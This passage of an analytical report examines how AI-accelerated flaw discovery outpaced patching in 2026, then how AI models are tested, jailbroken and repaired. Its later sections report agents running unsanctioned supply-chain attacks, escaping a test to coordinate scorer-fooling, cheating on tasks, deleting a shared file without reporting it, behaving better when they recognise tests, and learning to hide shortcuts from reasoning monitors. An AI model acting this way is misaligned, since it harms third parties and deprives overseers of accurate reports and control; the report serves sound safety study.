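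The decline was slow, since it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so some of the decline might reflect less interest in old code. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) examined OpenSSL, encryption software that many websites rely on, after the discovery of a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014. By the end of 2016, developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The study concluded that a low number of known flaws may only mean that nobody has looked very hard.

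Still, the OpenBSD study has much better dates than Rescorla's and gives good evidence that the number of old flaws can fall. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended it to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both OpenBSD and Firefox became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure. OpenBSD was a favourable case, because its developers were unusually careful and at least 61% of its code had not changed since the start of the original study. A product whose developers rewrite it every year might never show the same decline.

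Rescorla limited his argument to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws. He wrote that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, and that automatic patching would strengthen the case for disclosure. His objection is therefore strongest when discovery speeds up but patching does not.

### When finding faults faster helps

Suppose developers confirm faults at a rate a and fix them at a rate b. The backlog of known but unfixed faults then grows at the rate

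a − b

A team that confirms 20 faults a month and fixes 20 keeps its backlog stable. If a new AI tool raises confirmed faults to 100 a month but the team can fix only 30, the backlog grows by 70 a month and reaches 840 after a year. At 30 fixes a month, the last fault in the queue would wait 28 months.

This backlog doesn't by itself make the program more dangerous, because the faults were there before anyone found them. Knowing about them can help, because the team can fix the worst ones first. If only five of the 100 new faults each month are serious, the team has plenty of time to fix those. But it has to judge correctly which ones are serious, and a list of 840 unfixed faults would be very valuable to an attacker who stole it.

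Faster discovery makes a system safer if its faults are finite, fixes are quick and sound, and defenders find the faults first.

Any one version of a program has a finite number of faults, but developers keep adding code. If a team fixes 30 faults a month and its new code brings in 40, the program gains 10 faults a month. The company whose developers doubled their output with AI would need to introduce fewer faults with each change, or fix more of them, to keep the total from rising. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, explains that finding and removing vulnerabilities makes sense as a policy if few remain, but if there will always be many, money is better spent on distributing patches quickly and designing systems that can withstand attacks.

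A fix protects users only once they install it, so the rate that matters most is how fast people do so. The fix also has to work, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault with no limit on how much harm it does. Strictly, evidence from earlier tests no longer applies after a repair, so testers have to build up a new clean record. If AI also writes the repairs, b may rise along with a, but someone still has to check that each repair is sound.

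Defenders have some advantages in finding faults first. They have the source code and can often afford more computing power, and developers can search a new version before anyone else sees it. They lose much of this lead if attackers get the same tools while old software is still in use. Attackers can also study a patch to work out which flaw it fixes, and an AI model that finds flaws quickly may do this quickly too. A month's head start with a new tool helps a company that can patch all its customers in a week much more than one whose customers take a year.

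## What happened when AI made software flaws quick to find?

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start of this kind through an effort it calls Project Glasswing. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them on its own. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, so that they could fix its flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

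Finding software flaws became much faster within months, while checking and fixing them still depended on people. This was close to a natural experiment in what happens to a backlog when discovery speeds up and repair doesn't keep pace. The experiment isn't perfectly clean, because discovery was already rising. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that submissions to the US government's vulnerability database were a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also notes that part of the later jump may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

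Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by the speed of finding them.

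### From candidate to patch

Anthropic calls each possible flaw its models flag a "candidate". One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers, who look after the code, often as volunteers, write and release a patch and may also publish a security advisory. Users then have to install the patch, a step Anthropic's figures do not cover. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

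By custom, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives users time to update.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The flaws are in the code whether or not anyone reports them, but these maintainers were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, which take time to disprove. Anthropic says a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer who can work on only one bug at a time would fix about six in 90 days. If 20 reports arrived together, about 14 would still be unfixed at the 90-day deadline.

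### The backlog in Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of these steps on a dashboard for its open-source work.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

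The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the patched share doubled. In the 23 weeks between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. If Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog at about 23 patches a week.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why there were so few patches. Most of the 90-day periods had only just begun, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded. The first reason was fair at the time but explains little now, because by September the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, found that the dashboard then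 showed 421 patches. Even if every patch fixed one of those 1,596 flaws, 1,175 had gone more than 90 days without a known patch.

Work also piles up before it reaches the maintainers. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the others, although someone else had already reported some of them. In June, Garrity (2026) calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to process all its candidates. Since then it has found new ones more than four times as fast as it has reported them. At its reporting pace since May, the remaining 32,900 would take over four years to report, though many would presumably be ruled out during checking.

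### How reliable are these figures?

Nearly two thirds of the reports in November had no outside check, so some are false alarms and the true backlog is smaller than 4,458. Even if all the unchecked reports were false and every patch fixed a checked one, the backlog would still have more than tripled, from 370 in May to 1,233 in November. In that case, maintainers would have patched 629 of 1,862 real flaws, or 34%.

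The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, which suggests that most unchecked reports are sound. Maintainers can be harder to convince. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports are very few compared with more than 6,000 reviews, but security firms and maintainers also judge bugs by different standards. A firm counts a bug as valid if it can reproduce it, even when the maintainers have good reason not to fix it, for example because the faulty code doesn't normally run.

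Claude also tends to overrate how serious a flaw is. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare Claude's rating with the maintainers', Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every flaw is rated high or critical, the rating doesn't help maintainers decide what to fix first.

The patch count of 629, by contrast, is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to search for the patch. Outsiders cannot easily check the count, because Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding, has lagged well behind the dashboard. At first each entry shows only a hash, a code computed from the finding's details, which lets others confirm later that Anthropic has not altered them. In June the ledger listed 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. In September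 it listed 202, while the dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial reason to criticise other people's, but anyone could compare these numbers.

### Some organisations repair much faster

Some organizations fixed flaws faster than the open-source projects in the table. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single Firefox release. In May, Anthropic began offering its business customers a tool that scans their code and proposes fixes, and in three weeks they used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, and Anthropic was promoting its product, but its explanation for the speed is convincing. The companies were fixing their own code, and their paid staff could decide on a change without waiting for a volunteer.

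Organisations with enough money can buy some of this capacity. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. A volunteer project that the bank also relies on can't afford to do the same, so the backlog grows fastest where many organisations depend on code that nobody is paid to maintain. Anthropic has partnered with an open-source security foundation to help maintainers deal with the bug reports.

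### More than 100,000 published vulnerabilities

Project Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the surge. Most countries and companies rely on a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each published vulnerability its own number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Both counts were already more than double the 2025 figure. In September, experts had expected 96,000 by the end of December.

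VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 of these entries, less than half a percent. That number probably excludes many flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching by many researchers and companies is behind "a majority of what we're seeing". Nobody can measure this directly, because CVE entries have no standard label for flaws that AI found.

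Some of the growth could come from people submitting trivial bugs, so Epoch AI looked only at high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 well-known sources, such as Apple, Oracle and the Linux project. In June, those sources published more than 3.5 times as many of these flaws as in any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Low-quality submissions are therefore unlikely to explain the surge.

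Microsoft's monthly security updates grew abruptly. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, puts the average before June at about 100 vulnerabilities a month. Microsoft fixed 622 in July, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Customers now have a month to consider about 14 times as many fixes as before.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

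Most vulnerabilities are never used in a known attack, so doubling the number of published vulnerabilities does not necessarily double the harm. Several organisations track exploitation, the use of a vulnerability in a real attack, but they count it differently.

| Source | What it counts | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit | Steady at about 1.4% |
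| Talos | Flaws of any age added to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, to September | Up 37%, while published flaws rose 105% |
| Google | Flaws published and exploited in the period, to August | From 10.5 a month to 18, up about 70% |

Because the number of published flaws doubled, VulnCheck's steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4%, about 670 of the 48,150 flaws published in 2025 would be exploited, compared with about 1,400 of the first 100,222 published in 2026.

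The Talos comparison comes from Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, and uses a list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. If published flaws rise by 105% and listed ones by 37%, the number of listed flaws per published flaw falls by a third. Rosendahl adds that the list grew by 30% the year before, so 37% is only slightly faster. But the list's growth has since sped up. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025.

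CISA adds old flaws to its list when attackers start using them or when somebody notices that they already have. About a third of the flaws on Rosendahl's chart dated from 2025 or earlier. The list is therefore a fairly good guide to what attackers are using now, but a poor test of whether newly found flaws are dangerous. It also shows that many organisations had not installed patches that had probably been available for a year or more, and finding flaws faster cannot solve that problem.

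Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers newer flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws published between January and August, or about one in 431. This is a sixth of VulnCheck's share, a difference that must largely reflect what each company can observe and what it accepts as evidence. The trend is more informative than the level. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025. Dividing the 127 by CVE.ICU's total for 2025 gives 0.26%, so the exploited share hardly changed in Google's data either, while the number rose.

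The figures for 2026 are also likely to grow, because attackers have had only weeks to use flaws published in October, compared with months for those published last January. Dontje notes that attackers had exploited only three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws, but he was writing in October. Researchers should repeat that count in a year.

All three sources therefore point to more exploitation, with increases ranging from about a third to a doubling. Talos is right that the number of published flaws greatly exaggerates the danger, but its data do not show that the danger stayed the same. The three sources also don't measure damage, and one flaw in a popular email server can harm more people than 50 in obscure programs. We don't know how many attacks the new patches prevented.

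### How quickly do attackers use a published flaw?

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker knows about it, and an n-day is one they exploit after it has become public. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) cites Google figures in which zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. ITPro calls this increase marginal, though it is more than a third. Subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws gives a rise in n-days from about 2.5 a month to seven, which accounts for most of the growth in exploited flaws.

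Publishing a flaw can let attackers exploit it before customers install the patch, as Rescorla worried in 2004. In early 2026, for example, an AI research agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of publication, and five more groups within seven. Although the agent was working for defenders, customers who took a week to install the patch were already exposed.

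Google's researchers say attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, because this is easier than finding new flaws. Attackers exploited published flaws quickly before these models existed, and we cannot tell from a count of attacks which tools were used. But the pattern is what we would expect if AI had made that work easier.

The flaws that AI finds may also be more useful to attackers. Google judged that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. It rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low risk, against 69% of the rest. Google attributes much of this difference to people pointing AI agents at the most sensitive parts of a system. That seems sensible for defenders, as long as they can fix what the agents find.

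### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

An organisation that expects to be attacked within days has good reason to install a patch before testing it properly. In the week from 12 November 2026, outages hit large American organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Federal Aviation Administration briefly halted flights across the country. The Next Web's *Banks and the NSA reportedly blame US outages on patches* (2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed patches for AI-found flaws had caused the outages.

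The public evidence is much thinner. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reviews nine of the outages and identifies only one, at the NSA, that news reports explicitly connected with patching vulnerabilities. Staff there were patching PHP, a common programming language, and some systems did not come back up as expected. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes three days of trouble on the agency's classified network. Even in this case, it was unclear at the time whether AI or a person had found the flaws, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026).

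The known causes of the other outages vary:

- **Microsoft:** Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect in Windows that made servers unresponsive when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the defect to an update four months earlier, which need not have been a security patch.
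- **The FAA:** work to replace old copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded the network with data, according to Zahn (2026), in *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*.
- **Workday**, which runs payroll systems: services at its backup site wrote to the live databases by mistake, much as the shop's coding agent might have done.
- **Apple:** the company mentioned an internal update without describing it.

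Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from "maintenance and technical changes". That explanation doesn't rule out hurried patching in some of them. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told Zahn that nobody had fully explained anything. For now it is reasonable to blame patching for the NSA's outage and to treat the causes of the others as unknown.

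Still, more patches should cause more failures if people test each one no better than before. Suppose each patch has one chance in 10,000 of causing a serious outage. An organisation that installs 170 a month, about the number Microsoft issued in October 2025, would have an outage roughly every five years, while one that installs 1,400 a month would have one roughly every seven months. This is only a rough guide, because real patches come in bundles and don't fail independently, but it shows why a patching policy that worked for years could suddenly start to cause outages.

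Anthropic advises organisations to shorten the time they spend testing and installing patches. It also recommends protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login. These work like Ashby's buffering, because they can stop an attack through a flaw nobody has found yet. They also give staff time to test a patch, which reduces the pressure to choose between risking an attack and risking an outage.

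### Will the surge end when old code runs out of flaws?

Dontje expects the surge in reported flaws to level off. He argues that AI models are working through decades of old code in widely used software, and that the amount of such code is limited. When researchers discovered new kinds of bug in the past, reports rose sharply and later levelled off. Developers can also run the same models on new code before they release it, which should leave fewer flaws to find later. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, already sees signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches has peaked, according to a Register headline that Hendrix and Faler cite.

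Older evidence gives this view some support. Reports of old flaws in OpenBSD fell as people kept searching, though it took years. The new data also shows signs of overlap, since Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If many researchers are searching the same code, they should increasingly find the same flaws, and the number of new ones should drop.

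But the number of old flaws found depends on the model used to search for them. Firefox 150 came only two versions after Firefox 148, so most of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped to find were probably already in the code when Mozilla searched it with Claude Opus 4.6. If Mozilla had judged by the older model's results, it might have thought that few flaws were left. Each stronger model could start another surge of discoveries in code that seemed clean after the previous model's search.

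The counts so far do not show a general peak. Microsoft's total rose by 45% from September to October. Anthropic had 26,153 candidate flaws in Garrity's September analysis and 37,966 by early November. It added more in those two months than in the previous three and a half, though the increase partly reflects how much code Anthropic chose to scan and how often it updated its figures. Linux has unusually many skilled people examining its code, so Torvalds may well be right about Linux even if his claim does not hold for less popular projects.

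Predictions from security companies and AI developers deserve less weight than these counts. In November Anthropic's deputy security chief reportedly warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" would come within months and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Anthropic sells both the models that find flaws and a tool that fixes them. Dontje's recommendations include products from Cisco, which owns Talos. Either forecast could still be right, but neither includes a count of how many flaws remain.

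Researchers could test the claim that old code is running out of flaws by repeating Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study on other software. This time they could also measure how hard people were searching, by recording which model found each flaw and how much computing it used.

Even if discovery really peaked, the repairs would remain unfinished. At their pace so far, the open-source maintainers in Anthropic's figures would still be working on old reports in 2030 even if no new ones arrived. AI can help write the patches, as it did for Anthropic's business customers, but people still have to check and install them. Paying more people to maintain shared code would probably improve security more now than finding another 10,000 candidate flaws.

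## Does faster testing find and fix the faults of AI systems themselves?

A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and rewrite them. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developer adjusted together in training, and nobody can reliably pick out the few that lead it to delete a file it should have kept. Developers therefore look for faults by giving the model tasks and watching what it does, and repair many of them by training it further. AI has made this search much faster, as it did for software, but it has not made the repairs much more dependable.

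### How people and AI systems test a model

Human red teamers try to make a model do things it should refuse to do. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which anyone can try this for prize money. It held one in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a contest in November 2026 drew 5.7 million attempts in 12 days, about eight times as many per day, with 157,308 successes. The success rate fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, but the two contests used different models and may have counted attempts differently, so the rates are weak evidence of whether safeguards improved.

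In automated testing, one AI model invents a situation and simulates everything in it, including the user, websites and files. The model under test acts in this simulation, and a third model can score the transcript. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra was told only to complete a cybersecurity test but also attacked targets that were out of bounds. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It did such things more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so 29.2%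 is the rate at which Astra attempted these attacks in the simulations, and the rate of successful attacks in public use should be lower.

AISI had good reason to simulate everything, because testing a capable agent can now cause the kind of harm the test was meant to prevent. The Hugging Face incident in July began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. During a routine test of its own, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

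Automation also helps with reading the results, since no human team could read millions of transcripts. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, after an AI monitor searched the transcripts for actions outside the rules. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by building a shortcut into each task that a program can detect if the agent takes it. This is similar to planting errors to check whether a human reviewer is paying attention, and it has the same weakness, because an agent might avoid the planted shortcut and find another.

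Auditors from outside the developer use the same methods. AISI also attacks the monitors that AI companies use on their own agents. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, so the work depends on the companies continuing to give it access.

### How long do a model's safeguards hold?

AISI measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. The experts look for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many such requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months for some kinds of dangerous request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, likewise gives a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart.

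This is progress, but it is uneven. Companies have concentrated on a few kinds of misuse, and the same team may need only 10 minutes to get a well-defended model to produce something less dangerous. The time needed also varies widely between companies, from about 30 minutes for one firm's latest model to about five hours for another's.

AISI's team has so far got past the safeguards of every model it has tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. According to Penligent, a security firm that summarised OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before that model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. AISI's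 later tests of GPT-6 Astra don't show whether its safeguards last longer, because the testers had turned the relevant ones off, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes.

A safeguard that takes full-time experts seven hours to break may be enough to stop an amateur, who would need longer and might lose their account first. It is much less of an obstacle to a criminal group or a government. People can also share a jailbreak once someone has found it, so others don't have to repeat the work.

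A low success rate per attempt can be similarly misleading. In Gray Swan's November contest, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the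 deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 125 runs could have a true cheating rate of up to 2.4%. But chance cannot explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Some of the most capable agents cheat least, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of capability.

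The scores also suggest that developers can reduce cheating from one version to the next, as Anthropic apparently did between Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private, so developers can't simply train on them. But the company has commercial ties to the industry. It pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so outsiders can check them for odd patterns.

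A good score on one test is a poor guide to scores on the others. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's on tests for cheating, but were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in material the agent reads. A company choosing an agent for its online shop would need to know which weakness matters more there.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Agents can find clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed test environment. Despite some precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

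This shows that an agent can recognise a test, but not that it will act differently when it does. Evidence that a model may act differently came in 2025, when OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive people or secretly break rules. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved less when it thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

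Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always follows the rule in those. It will break the rule in only 1% of tests. If the next version recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.2%. The developer would report a fivefold improvement, even though the agent would still break the rule in 5% of real tasks.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. A model that detects that a website is imaginary may attack it because no one can get hurt, so AISI's 29.2% could overstate what GPT-6 Astra would do to real projects. Models also sometimes break rules they have recognised. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Tests still catch a great deal of bad behaviour,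 but a clean result is weaker evidence than it would be for a program that can't detect when it is being tested.

Records of real use avoid this problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints that users posted online, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

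### Forecasting faults too rare to see in tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use a small sample of queries to predict some faults that appear only at the scale of real use.

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a particular bad behaviour. For most queries this chance is far too small to measure by asking repeatedly. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, so researchers can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its fragments, even if the model never writes that answer.

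They then look at the queries with the highest probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. In simplified form,

−log(p_max) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where n is the number of queries, p_max is the highest elicitation probability among them, and C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the worst queries in their sample.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has one chance in a million of producing a recipe for a dangerous chemical. With base-10 logarithms, the left side of the formula is then 6. If it shrinks by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 queries, about 3.4 for 100,000 and about 2.5 for a million. The worst of a million queries would therefore have about one chance in 340 of producing the recipe. A tester who asked the original 1,000 queries once each would almost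 certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This is a big improvement on the rule of three, which requires more tests than uses to rule out a single failure. Even so, 10,000 test queries would support a forecast for only ten million real ones, and a popular chatbot may receive far more than that. To cover a billion, the developer would need about a million test queries.

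Like the rule of three, the forecast depends on the test queries resembling real ones and works less well against attackers. It also covers only behaviours somebody has thought to look for. For example, the developer would be unlikely to calculate the chance that an agent trusts a settings file that a colleague changed last week.

Another approach is to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that people can study how it arises. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this efficiently. One simple method collects real examples by asking the model repeatedly, then trains a copy of the model to produce more of them. No training method from earlier research beat it. However, it takes a lot of computation for the rarest faults, because the model must be asked many times before the first examples appear.

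### How a repair can hide the fault

When a programmer patches a program, she can run the old attack again and read the changed lines to see why it no longer works. Developers can also run the old test on a retrained model, but they can't read the change. If they penalised a behaviour, the model may have learned to stop or to do it less visibly, and either would improve its test score.

Google discovered an example of this by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone watching only the reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. But features associated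 with cheating became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly a fourfold increase. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty very likely caused the change.

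This was a single small run that did not contribute to any released model, and it can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode matters beyond Google because AI monitors at other companies, such as the one that watches OpenAI's coding agents, also check models' reasoning for signs of trouble.

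Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why penalties can have this effect. Breaking a safety rule pays off in training when

g > d × c

where g is the extra reward for breaking the rule, d is the chance that the monitor notices and c is the penalty if it does. Suppose breaking a rule earns 10 extra points and getting caught costs 50. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule loses 5 points on average. But if the model stumbles on a variant that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, that variant gains 5 points on average, so training makes it more common. A better monitor raises d, but the model goes on learning to evade it. Baum concludes that more training can make a model less safe.

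His analysis shows what behavior training rewards but does not measure how often models learn it. The low cheating rates of some models suggest that developers can often avoid the worst of this behavior. He also warns that a model that can tell safety training from task training may learn to follow the rules only during safety training. A model's ability to tell such settings apart can therefore undermine attempts to correct its behavior as well as tests of it.

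Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a repair more like a software patch. When a monitor detects cheating during training, their method stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of numbers, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors. If it works on large models, it would be an advance, because developers could remove a fault without teaching the model to hide it.

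Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of penalizing the trait after it appears.

### Does a repair carry over to new situations?

A repair to a model may protect only the situations that resemble the repair's training examples, whereas a patch to a program's password-checking function protects every part of the program that uses the function. If a developer trains an agent on a thousand cases in which it should not erase a database, the agent may learn to leave databases alone but still delete a company's mailing list.

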